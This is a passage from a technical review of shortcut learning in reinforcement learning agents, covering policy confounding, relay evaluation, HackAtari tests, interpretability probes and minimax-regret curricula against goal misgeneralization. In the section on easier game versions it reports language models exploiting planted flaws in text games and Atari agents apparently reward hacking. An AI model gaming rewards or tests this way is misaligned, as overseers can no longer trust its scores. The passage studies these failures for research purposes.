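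Continued exploration helped even with the small buffer. DQN could again cope with the ice when it kept a final exploration rate of 0.1, meaning it took a random action one time in ten. PPO has no such setting, so the researchers replaced 20% of its actions with random ones, and its reward in the icy maze no longer declined. Random actions also helped in Diversion but were not enough in Key2Door.

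*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) calculates how often an agent next to the door has the key in a slightly different version of Key2Door. Even an agent that moves at random has it 83.2% of the time, because it starts near the key. An agent that picks the best move 90% of the time has it 99.9% of the time. This version has only two possible moves, so a perfect agent would still make the best move 90% of the time if 20% of its moves were replaced with random ones. It would therefore almost never be next to the door without the key. Starting some training episodes near the door would give the agent that experience directly.

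The variety of policies that produced the data therefore matters more in a training schedule than the amount of data. This is a concern for deployment-efficient learning, which limits how many different policies gather data and is covered in a later section. Training for longer can also do harm. The PPO agents in the T-Maze used the signal near the goal after 10,000 steps but ignored it after 100,000, so stopping earlier might have given a more reliable agent. However, reward in the ordinary maze would not have shown when to stop. A large replay buffer may only postpone the problem, because a long enough run eventually replaces the early experience.

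More exploration is not always possible. Suau and colleagues point out that random actions can be dangerous in safety-critical tasks, and that too much noise changes which policy is best. One alternative in a simulator is domain randomisation, which varies the environment itself.

### Is on-policy training to blame?

Suau's later paper traces at least part of PPO's failure to a common implementation detail, so on-policy training may be less of a cause than the comparison between PPO and DQN suggests.

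The size of each PPO update depends on the action's advantage,

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *Q* is the reward to expect after taking action *a* and *V* is the average reward to expect in that state. Suppose the agent in Key2Door uses only its location to estimate *V*. If it nearly always has the key next to the door, *V* there is close to 1, and yet another success hardly changes the policy. A rare visit without the key produces a large surprise.

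The table shows Suau's figures for an agent that is next to the door and moves towards it.

| Chance of picking the best move | How often it has the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If *V* were not subtracted, the corresponding values would be 1 and 0 in every row. The frequent successes would then dominate the updates, and the informative failures would contribute nothing.

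Most versions of PPO normalise the advantages, rescaling them within each batch of training data. This removes the effect, because a batch of tiny advantages still produces updates of the usual size. Suau trained agents using PPO without normalisation, and they did well in the altered versions of all three grid worlds. In Key2Door, they failed again when he put normalisation back. Agents trained on *Q* instead of the advantage did poorly in all three. Larger batches helped those agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

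So on-policy training does not have to produce the habit, at least in these small worlds, but the variety of the data may still matter. In the T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages kept using many different routes, while those trained on *Q* settled on one route per signal. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of weighting rare experiences more heavily from the effect of more varied experiences. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, and says that using the advantage doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the right causes.

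### Taking over from a stranger

Suau and colleagues built their grid worlds to make the problem visible, and they leave open how much it matters in realistic settings. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) give some idea of this in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, using simulated robots. They let one agent start a run and another take over in the middle, a procedure they call relay evaluation.

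The researchers trained 160 agents, 10 for each of four types of algorithm in each of four environments. Each environment has a different robot body that the agent must keep moving, such as a humanoid or a four-legged "ant". Every agent produced 200 runs, and the researchers picked five moments from each of the 100 runs with the highest reward. Other agents then took over from those moments. Since the first agent was doing well, a capable agent should be able to continue. The researchers counted a failure when the simulator ended the run, for example because the robot fell.

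Each cell in the table gives two failure rates. The first is for agents continuing their own runs, and the second is for agents taking over a run from a separately trained agent that used the same algorithm.

| Robot | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% → 81.6% | 0.9% → 38.0% | 0.6% → 60.5% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% → 70.1% | 0.8% → 26.9% | 0.3% → 36.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% → 56.5% | 0.4% → 32.6% | 0.5% → 19.8% |
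| Ant | 1.0% → 3.5% | 0.6% → 2.7% | 1.1% → 10.0% |

SAC and TD3, which are off-policy algorithms with replay buffers, also failed often. They did better than PPO on three of the four robots, which fits the grid-world results, but storing the agent's own past experience was not enough. A humanoid can be in far more positions than an agent in a small maze, and one agent's history may cover few of them. Ant is the exception, probably because a four-legged robot rarely falls over.

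Lan and colleagues observed that each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a particular posture. When an agent took over, it had to move the robot into its own posture without falling. Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding, in which agents fit their actions to the postures their own policy produces.

That interpretation is plausible but unproven, because an agent may fall either because it relied on a misleading cue or because it never learned what to do in that position (incapacity). The T-Maze experiment could distinguish the two by switching only the signal. Relay evaluation changes the whole state, so it measures how far an agent's competence extends but doesn't identify a particular shortcut.

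The study supports the idea that varied data help. The researchers trained new SAC agents on the humanoid, starting many of their training runs from states that other agents had reached. The failure rate rose from the original 38.0% to 55.7% when the states came from only one other agent, perhaps because the new agents overfitted to that agent's style. It fell to 11.4% with eight other agents, and using 16 brought no further improvement.

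Training so many extra agents takes a lot of computation, so Lan and colleagues also tried restarting an agent from states it had visited earlier. They chose states from which it had once done well but now predicted relatively little reward. The failure rate fell to 5.8%, with no loss of reward in ordinary runs. Results varied a lot between pairs of agents, but the improvement is large. It came from changing where training runs start, with the same algorithm and total number of steps.

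### More exploration in larger environments

Agents can also create a misleading cue across several levels. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) built a cross-shaped world with four training levels, each with its own background colour and starting position. The agent must reach the centre. If it only follows the best path, each colour goes with one direction, so it can choose its move by colour. If it also visits the other arms of the cross in each level, every colour appears with every direction, and colour no longer predicts the right move. PPO agents solved all four training levels but failed when the background was white.

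Their remedy, Explore-Go, begins each training run with a period of exploration that ignores reward. The agent then starts the task from wherever it ends up and learns only from what follows. PPO with Explore-Go performed much better with the white background. The method also raised reward on unseen levels in a first-person maze based on the game Doom and in Four Rooms, a grid world where agents trained on 200 levels.

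In Four Rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with DQN agents that explored throughout training. The agents that explored throughout saw more of the environment but did worse on unseen levels, and their estimates of future reward were less accurate. The researchers suggest that an agent gets a poor estimate of a state's value when it visits the state briefly without following its policy from there to the end. Wrong estimates can then create new spurious correlations. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate this trade-off between exploring more and estimating value accurately.

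In the cross-shaped world, only the colour had changed and the task was the same, so the result shows that a particular shortcut became weaker. In Four Rooms and the Doom maze, the researchers measured reward on unseen levels, and reward could rise for other reasons. An earlier paper on the method, *Explore-Go* (2024), reports that generalisation on Procgen improved in some games but not in others.

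### Handing work to another language model

Language-model agents increasingly continue work that another model began. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested such handoffs on 500 software repair tasks, with a weaker model starting and a stronger one from the same family, Claude or GPT, taking over. When the stronger model received the full record of the earlier work, it closed only 47% of the gap in success rate between the two Claude models, and 36% for GPT. When it received the edited files without the record, it closed 64% of the gap for Claude and 84% for GPT.

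This resembles the humanoid's trouble with an unfamiliar posture, but unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. When the stronger model started and the weaker one took over, removing the record made the results worse: the share fell from 50% to 28% for Claude and from 79% to 53% for GPT. Another model's record is unfamiliar whichever model starts, so its quality must matter too. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) reports that models could often finish a mathematical argument begun by a stronger model from the same family, which suggests that models don't have a general inability to continue another model's work.

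Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, removed the second model. They interrupted a model's reasoning on a problem it could solve and inserted part of its own reasoning about a different problem. Across 15 models, the average success rate on maths problems that all of them had reliably solved fell from 100% to 74.9%. The model with the best ordinary maths score, AM-Thinking-32B, recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. Ordinary scores were therefore a poor guide to how well a model recovers from a distraction. Li and Goyal also found that reinforcement learning can substantially improve recovery, so it does not necessarily make a model more fragile in this respect.

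None of these language-model studies tests policy confounding directly. A direct test would have to identify a cue that became reliable only because the model kept working the same way during training, and then change that cue without changing the task, as the researchers did with the signal in the T-Maze.

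## How can a test tell a shortcut from a general strategy?

Researchers usually test what an agent has learned by running it on levels it has never seen. This detects an agent that has memorised its training levels, but an agent that relies on a shortcut can still get a perfect score.

### Unseen levels

Researchers at OpenAI designed CoinRun for this kind of test. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. Every agent in the main comparison trained for 256 million steps. The researchers then stopped training and averaged each agent's results over 10,000 episodes, on its training levels and on new levels from the same generator. They repeated the experiment five times, with different training levels each time.

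The table shows the percentage of levels solved, for a small image network and for the larger design published with IMPALA.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Larger network, training | Larger network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
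| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The larger network's generalisation gap shrank from 33 points with 100 training levels to less than 2 points with 4,000. The small network still had a gap of 12 points with 4,000 levels. The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the task. In a game of random mazes, the gap was 24 points with 1,000 levels and disappeared at about 128,000.

Procgen applies the same idea to 16 games, and its standard protocol fixes the number of training levels so that results are comparable across studies. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), agents train on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, or on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, and are then tested on the full range of levels. PPO shows a significant gap between training and test performance in all 16 games.

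An unseen level differs from the training levels only in what the generator varies. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this includes the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. But CoinRun's generator doesn't vary the coin's position, so even the 98.3% in the bottom row can't show whether the agent was heading for the coin.

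CoinRun-Platforms, a second game from the CoinRun study, scatters several coins across each level, so an agent can't collect them all just by running to the end. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points in training and 2.2 on unseen levels. Agents trained on 102,400 levels averaged 13.8 on both. The gap also closes in CoinRun, where an agent can succeed while ignoring the coin, so a closed gap doesn't rule out a shortcut.

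Higher test scores also don't reveal why a remedy worked. In CoinRun, random actions during training raised scores on unseen levels more than any of the standard methods against overfitting that the researchers tried, such as masking parts of the image. Random actions can also weaken cues that an agent's own habits create, as they did in the T-Maze, but we can't tell from the CoinRun scores whether that happened in CoinRun too.

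### Changing one thing at a time

To find a shortcut, a tester has to separate the suspected cue from the task. The tester picks a cue, works out what the agent would do if it followed the cue and what it would do if it followed the intended rule, and then builds a situation where the two behaviours differ but everything else stays the same. Hiding the opponent in Pong, switching the signal in the T-Maze and adding a web index tag to a maths problem are all tests of this kind.

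In a made-up example, a generator builds rooms with two doors, and the agent earns 1 point for leaving through the door with a bell above it. The generator always paints that door blue and the other one grey. The agent has learned to walk to the blue door, and reaches it before time runs out in 95% of rooms.

The agent averages 0.95 points both on its 1,000 training rooms and on 1,000 new rooms, so its generalisation gap is zero. The tester then swaps the paint on the two doors in the new rooms, leaving the bell where it was. The agent still reaches the blue door 95% of the time and scores 0. An agent that had learned to look for the bell would still score 0.95.

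The test estimates

Δ(π) = E_ℓ [ *J*(π; ℓ, *c*′) − *J*(π; ℓ, *c*) ],

where π is the policy, ℓ is everything about a level apart from the cue, *c* is the cue's usual value, *c*′ is its changed value, and *J* is the average reward. E_ℓ means an average over levels. In the example, Δ is −0.95. The generalisation gap compares two sets of levels that share the same cue, whereas Δ compares each level with a copy of itself in which the cue is different. It is the causal effect of the cue on the agent's reward. A tester can replace the reward with any other behaviour, such as how often a language model searches the web.

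A test is more informative if it records the agent's actions as well as its score. If the agent had scored about 0.48 after the swap, it could have been choosing doors at random because the new combination confused it, or using the bell in some rooms and the paint in others. A score of 0 together with 950 visits to the blue door is much harder to explain without the shortcut.

Passive observation can't replace the change, however much data there is. Dillies and colleagues wrote a program that infers an Atari game's rules by fitting equations to values recorded from its memory. For Pong, the program used about 8,000 steps of play and produced the rule that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. That rule is wrong, but it was simpler than the true one and fitted the recording almost perfectly. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed in memory and checking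 whether the rule for the paddle changes with it.

A one-factor test also needs controls, because the change may do more than the tester intended. Testers can first check that the task is still solvable, for example by training a fresh agent on the changed version. A second change that is equally visible but should not matter also helps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something like this in Breakout, a game where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. One change recoloured the bricks, and another recoloured the score display and the wall above, so that both affected a similar number of pixels.

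Such controls matter because agents can fail for trivial reasons. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers could easily change the rules. They note that trained policies don't transfer directly between independent simulators of the same game, because small implementation details or a different random number generator can break them. If so, a drop in score after a change to the game could come from a side effect the tester didn't notice.

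The main weakness of one-factor tests is that the tester has to suspect the cue first. An agent that passes a test on door colour may still rely on the floor pattern. A later section covers a method that needs less guesswork, in which opponents are trained to search for an agent's failures.

### Easier versions of the same game

HackAtari is the largest published set of such changes for Atari. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the game's memory during play. In one version of Pong, it keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height while the ball is moving towards the agent.

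Blüml and colleagues tested six standard algorithms, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, on 17 games and 32 variations. The agents had trained only on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames. Every algorithm scored substantially lower on the variations overall.

The researchers also recruited 128 or 134 people (the paper gives both numbers) for 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it as a test and played one variation of it, for 15 minutes each. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation altered the maze.

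The table shows some of the scores, with the original game first and the variation second.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing: player's figure turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
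| Pong: opponent stops as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

Failure on an easier version of a game is stronger evidence of a shortcut than failure on a harder one. Even an agent with a sound general strategy will probably lose points when the game gets harder, but it should do at least as well as before when the game gets easier.

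Made-up numbers can illustrate how much the difficulty of the changed version matters. Suppose a tester initially considers a shortcut and a general strategy equally likely, and an agent with a shortcut has a 95% chance of losing points on any changed version. On a harder version, an agent with a general strategy might lose points 80% of the time, so a loss would raise the probability of a shortcut from 50% to only 54%. On an easier version, the general agent might lose points 10% of the time, so a loss would raise the probability to 90%.

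Difficulty can also change which strategy an agent uses. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploits in text games such as Wordle and tested five language models at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, cheating became steadily more common as the games got harder. Although this is reward hacking, it shows that an agent's behaviour on a hard version of a task may not reliably predict its behaviour on an easier one.

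The drops in the table don't all point to the same problem. Boxing is about as clear a case of a shortcut as these tests can give, because only a colour changed and PPO went from near-perfect play to a draw. PPO agents that received a simple map of object positions, without colours, scored 96 both before and after the change. In Kangaroo, the change removed the monkeys that agents punch for points, so the fall to zero seems to reflect reward hacking more than a misleading cue.

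Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, is harder to interpret. PPO scored 8 when all the cars stood still, but 39 in another version that stopped the cars at the edge. IMPALA scored 35 in the first version and 11 in the second. Each agent did badly in only one version, so stationary cars alone don't explain the low scores, and the scores aren't enough to tell which cue each agent uses.

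Blüml and colleagues measure the size of a drop with

PC = [ (*M*_mod − *R*_mod) − (*M*_orig − *R*_orig) ] / |*M*_orig − *R*_orig|,

where *M* is the agent's score, *R* is a random player's score, and the labels mark the modified and original games. A value of −100% means that the agent is no better than random on the modified game.

Subtracting the random player's score matters in games like Asterix. In one variation, PPO's score fell from 8,588 to 5,594, a loss of 35%, but a random player's score rose from 219 to 2,063. After subtracting the random scores, PPO's drop is 58%. The real drop may be larger, because subtraction doesn't fully correct the scores if the variation makes each item worth more points. IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218 in the same variation, but that increase is a poor measure of how much better it played.

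More recent results are similar. *JAXtari* reports that PPO agents generally scored lower on modified versions of 15 rewritten games, and rarely scored higher. The modifications covered a wider range of changes than HackAtari can make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. But PPO is an old algorithm, so these results don't show how the newest kinds of agent would do.

Vision-language models choose moves from screenshots and written instructions, and *AtariBench* (2026) found that in some games a small instruction about survival can change both the model's behaviour and its reward. The benchmark therefore runs each game for a fixed length of time instead of ending it when the player runs out of lives. A one-factor test of such a model would also have to keep the prompt the same in both versions. Otherwise, an effect of the instructions could look like an effect of the cue.

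### Is it fair to test agents on a changed game?

Testing a Pong agent against an opponent that stops moving seems a fair way to measure what the agent relies on, because two agents with the same score on the original game can behave very differently on the changed one. It would be unfair to use the test to pass or fail an agent trained only on ordinary Pong, because the agent's reward never depended on how it would handle such an opponent.

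A stronger objection is that any unfamiliar image might disrupt a neural network, whatever strategy it has learned. A red boxer may produce internal signals that the network never had to handle. By the definition used here, an agent that needs the boxer to be a particular colour still has a shortcut, but this is less interesting than finding that the agent doesn't understand boxing. One way to separate the two explanations is to recombine familiar elements, as in the door example, where the agent has seen blue doors, grey doors and bells many times. Another is to predict a specific wrong action, because an agent that was only confused wouldn't go to the blue door 950 times out of 1,000.

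The comparison with people is also open to objections. People know from everyday life that a parked car is easier to avoid than a moving one, and they could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents could not. They also played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice rather than from the change. In Pong, the uncertainty ranges for people's two scores overlap heavily, and the agents' score of −15 after the change was about what people scored on the normal game.

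These points weaken the claim in the paper's title that agents are "not even close to Human Intelligence". They weaken the claim about shortcuts less, because the human scores are used there only to check that the variations are not harder. People's scores at least doubled in Freeway and Frostbite, and practice alone is unlikely to explain that. Training an agent directly on the variation would provide a similar check without the problem of human background knowledge.

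Blüml and colleagues also note that they have no common scale for how much each variation changes the difficulty, so a 50% drop in one game may not be as serious as a 50% drop in another. They also worry that if HackAtari becomes popular, developers may tune their agents to its particular changes. Keeping some variations secret would help, for the same reason that unseen levels do.

### How many agents to test

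The random seed alone can change which cue an agent learns, as in the mazes with gems and lines, so judging a training method requires training several agents. If one training run in ten produces an agent with the general strategy, there is a 73% chance that three runs would produce none, and a 35% chance that ten runs would produce none. HackAtari and *JAXtari* both report results from three seeds, which is enough to establish a large average drop but not to estimate how often a method avoids the shortcut. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses five seeds for its HackAtari tests, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses ten agents per algorithm and tests them after every million training steps.

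Averaging the results can hide the same information. Blüml and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so that a few extreme scores don't distort the average. Suppose eight agents play the changed version of Pong, and two score 18 while six score −15. The interquartile mean is −15, because both scores of 18 are dropped. A study of whether a training schedule prevents shortcuts should also report each agent's score, since the two agents that coped with the change may be the most interesting ones.

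If both versions of a level use the same random seeds, chance events such as the ball's starting direction affect both scores alike, so the test needs fewer episodes to measure the effect of the cue.

### Looking inside the network

Behavioural tests rule out shortcuts one at a time, so they cannot fully prove that an agent has a general strategy. Direct evidence would have to come from the network's internal workings. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found such evidence in an agent that plays Sokoban (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*).

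In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent had no built-in search procedure or model of the game, and it learned from reward over 250 million training steps. Its network runs three rounds of internal computation before each move and stores its working state as a grid of numbers that matches the board.

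Bush and colleagues suspected that the agent used this grid to hold a plan. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict two things about each square from the numbers stored there. One was whether the agent would next step onto the square, and from which direction. The other was whether it would next push a box off the square, and in which direction. The probes predicted both far better than similar probes that saw only the board.

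The plans also improved before the agent moved. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing. In some levels, the agent seemed to start with an obvious route, find that it was blocked, and replace it with a longer one. It appeared to search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

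A probe can pick up information that a network contains but doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route. In its own representation *g* of a square, they added the probe's direction *w* for the plan they wanted:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*.

Researchers added directions to the agent's network that marked squares on the short route as "never step here" and pointed the agent towards the long one. With these directions in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random directions of similar size. It pushed a box along the longer route in 80.6% of levels, compared with 4.1% for random directions. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%. The 200 levels of each type came from only 25 designs, which the researchers reflected and rotated.

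This is good evidence that reward alone can produce something like a general procedure. The agent also formed sensible plans in situations outside its training, such as levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. As its plans developed during training, so did its ability to solve more levels when given time to compute.

But planning doesn't rule out a shortcut. A CoinRun agent could plan a route around every enemy and still be aiming for the end of the level instead of the coin. The Sokoban probes show how the agent gets boxes to targets, but a tester would need a one-factor test to learn what the agent uses to recognise a target. The Sokoban agent also received the board as symbols, without the colours and backgrounds that misled agents in other games.

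Probes, like other one-factor tests, reveal only what researchers think to look for. The two concepts that worked here suit a game played on a grid and a network whose layout matches that grid. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

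## Does the choice and order of training tasks prevent shortcuts?

A level that exposes a shortcut in a test can also help to remove it in training. In the blue door example, training in rooms with swapped paint would encourage the agent to look for the bell. Such levels may be very rare in training, though, and training for longer doesn't make them more common. A curriculum can, by choosing which levels the agent trains on.

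Suppose the cue and the goal disagree in 1% of levels. A shortcut that earns a reward of 0 on those levels and 1 on the rest averages 0.99, while a general strategy averages 1. Dropping the shortcut gains only 0.01, and the agent may lose more than that while it is still learning the alternative. If a curriculum makes those levels half of training, the shortcut averages 0.5 and the gain from dropping it rises to 0.5. Training ten times as long at the original 1% would show the agent ten times as many of these levels, but the shortcut would still work in 99% of the levels behind each update.

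### How a curriculum chooses levels

Domain randomisation is the simplest rule. A person decides which features of a level can vary, and a program draws each new level at random, regardless of how the agent is doing. Levels that separate the cue from the goal therefore appear only as often as random sampling produces them.

Many random levels teach the agent little, which *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives as the reason for replaying some levels more than others. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced a widely used way to do this. At the start of each episode, a program decides at random whether to draw a new level or repeat an old one. After the agent has played, the program scores the level by how far the value network's predictions were from the reward that followed. The probability of repeating a level is

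*P* = (1 − ρ) *P*_S + ρ *P*_C,

where *P*_S favours levels with high scores and *P*_C favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, since an old score describes an earlier policy. *P*_S is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), with the highest-scoring level ranked first. With the settings that worked best on Procgen, ρ and β were both 0.1. The second-ranked level then has about a thousandth of the top level's weight in *P*_S, so roughly nine repeats in ten go to whichever level currently has the highest score.

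The score is based on the idea that reward is hardest to predict on levels at the edge of an agent's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Reward is easy to predict on levels the agent has mastered or always fails.

Jiang and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and compared their method of choosing levels with uniform sampling. Their method raised average reward on unseen levels by 28% and narrowed the generalisation gap, with statistically significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. In CoinRun, the score rose from 8.6 to 8.8. The study did not measure whether agents learned shortcuts. The coin is at the end of every CoinRun training level, so no way of choosing among the 200 levels would have separated the two.

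A more direct way to find an agent's failures is to search for levels with high regret. Using *J*(π; ℓ) for the average reward of policy π on level ℓ, regret is

*G*(π; ℓ) = max_π′ *J*(π′; ℓ) − *J*(π; ℓ).

If a shortcut earns 0 on a level where the best policy earns 1, its regret is 1. On an impossible level, every policy earns 0, so the regret is 0. Choosing levels by regret therefore distinguishes impossible levels from those where the agent is making a mistake, while choosing the levels where the agent earns least does not.

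Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, turned this into an algorithm called PAIRED. It trains three neural networks together: the agent people want to use, a second agent, and an adversary that designs levels, such as mazes.

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the starting point, the goal and then the walls.
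2. Both agents play the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the second agent's best reward minus the first agent's average reward.
4. The first agent learns to lower this number, while the second agent and the adversary learn to raise it.

The adversary gains nothing from an impossible maze, because both agents fail it. Once the first agent masters one kind of maze, the adversary has to find another to keep the estimate high.

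Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes that people had designed. In the Labyrinth maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained on the lowest-reward levels and 0% for those trained with domain randomisation. In the one called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. The experiment shows that PAIRED agents became better at navigating difficult mazes, but it can't show whether PAIRED removes a shortcut, because no cue had been planted to point to the goal.

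### What minimax regret guarantees

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies that question directly, first mathematically and then experimentally. It calls levels "distinguishing" if the intended goal and the wrong goal lead to different behaviour in them, as in the keys and chests example.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that pursuing the wrong goal can reduce the reward by more than *C* on each distinguishing level. Ordinary training aims to maximize average reward, but in practice it stops at a policy within some margin ε of the best. The researchers prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal on every level and loses more than β*C* in average reward in deployment.

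For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.01 of the best average reward, an agent that uses the shortcut can meet that threshold. If 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing and *C* is 0.9, the agent then loses more than 0.81 of a possible reward of 1. The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy with the smallest regret under the worst possible mix of levels, Λ:

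min_π max_Λ *G*(π; Λ).

If the agent can see everything relevant about its level, a single policy can be optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy with worst-case regret of at most ε also has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the one it meets in deployment. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how common distinguishing levels were in the original training data, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the shortcut is.

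The guarantee depends on some demanding assumptions. The adversary must be able to choose any level that could appear in deployment, and it must find the worst ones. If it falls short, the guarantee weakens in proportion. The reward must also be correct on the distinguishing levels. The researchers acknowledge that reward functions can be wrong in unusual situations, which is a serious qualification because the method selects for those situations.

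### Testing the guarantee on three known shortcuts

The experiments used three small grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze:

- "Cheese in the corner" is a version of the cheese maze of Langosco and colleagues, with the top left corner as the wrong goal.
- In "cheese on a dish", the cheese and a dish are usually in the same place. The wrong goal is the dish.
- "Keys and chests" is a version of their game with keys, with collecting keys for their own sake as the wrong goal.

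The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, as well as testing 0% and 100%. They trained agents for 200 million steps in the cheese games and 400 million in the keys game. Each round of domain randomisation used 256 levels and 128 steps per level, so a cheese agent saw roughly 1.6 million levels. At a share of 0.001%, about 16 of those would have been distinguishing levels.

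They compared domain randomisation with two methods that favour levels with high estimated regret. One was a version of prioritised level replay that scores levels by estimated regret and trains the agent only on levels from its store. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with the highest estimated regret. In the main experiments, the edits could vary a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

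Each method estimated regret in one of two ways. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's recent average reward from the highest reward it has earned on that level. The exact one uses a separate program to compute the highest possible reward, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

With domain randomisation, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal in the corner and keys games until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough. When 1% of levels were distinguishing in the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the cheese, and some methods did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every share above zero.

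These results are stronger evidence about shortcuts than a rise in reward on ordinary unseen levels, because the researchers tested agents on distinguishing levels and also measured how well they achieved the wrong goal. Agents that failed to reach the cheese still tended to reach the corner or the dish, and they performed well on ordinary levels, so they did not fail for lack of competence. In most cases, the regret-based methods also worked as intended during training, picking distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them.

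However, agents trained with some methods had blind spots. When the researchers placed the cheese at each of 122 positions in one maze, these agents did badly at certain positions. That test used only one training run for each setting.

The regret-based methods had the advantage of more computing time, because playing extra levels to estimate regret roughly doubled the length of a run in the cheese games. To test whether more training could have the same effect, the researchers extended domain randomisation in the dish game to 1,500 million steps. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, domain randomisation still performed worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods had after 200 million. Longer training can therefore remove a shortcut, but in this game choosing levels by regret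 worked much better.

In the dish game, the results also depended on how many parts of the agent's observation showed the dish. Each observation consists of several grids of zeros and ones, and in the main experiment six grids showed the dish but only one showed the cheese. When only one grid showed the dish, all the methods, including domain randomisation, did fairly well even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding grids made agents trained with domain randomisation more likely to pursue the dish, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour cues that are easy to extract. It had little effect on the regret-based methods.

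Training on the levels where the agent earned the least reward failed completely, as one would expect, since this method favors impossible levels. In the corner game, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the stored levels for most training mixes, compared with 18% of ordinary generated levels. The agents did poorly even on ordinary levels.

### Estimating regret

The clearest failure came in the keys game, where ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than plain domain randomisation, although ACCEL with exact regret did well. The distinguishing levels of that game have only three chests, so the agent is unlikely to earn a high reward by chance. If it has never earned a high reward on a level, the practical estimate gives that level low regret, however badly the agent is playing. The edits seem to have made things worse by filling the store with more levels that only appeared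 to have high regret.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, also found this problem in an agent trained to steer a simulated robot. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved, and compared two common regret estimates with its success rate. The estimate based on the highest reward the agent had earned tended to rise slightly with the success rate. The one based on the value network's errors was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn, but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered also got high scores.

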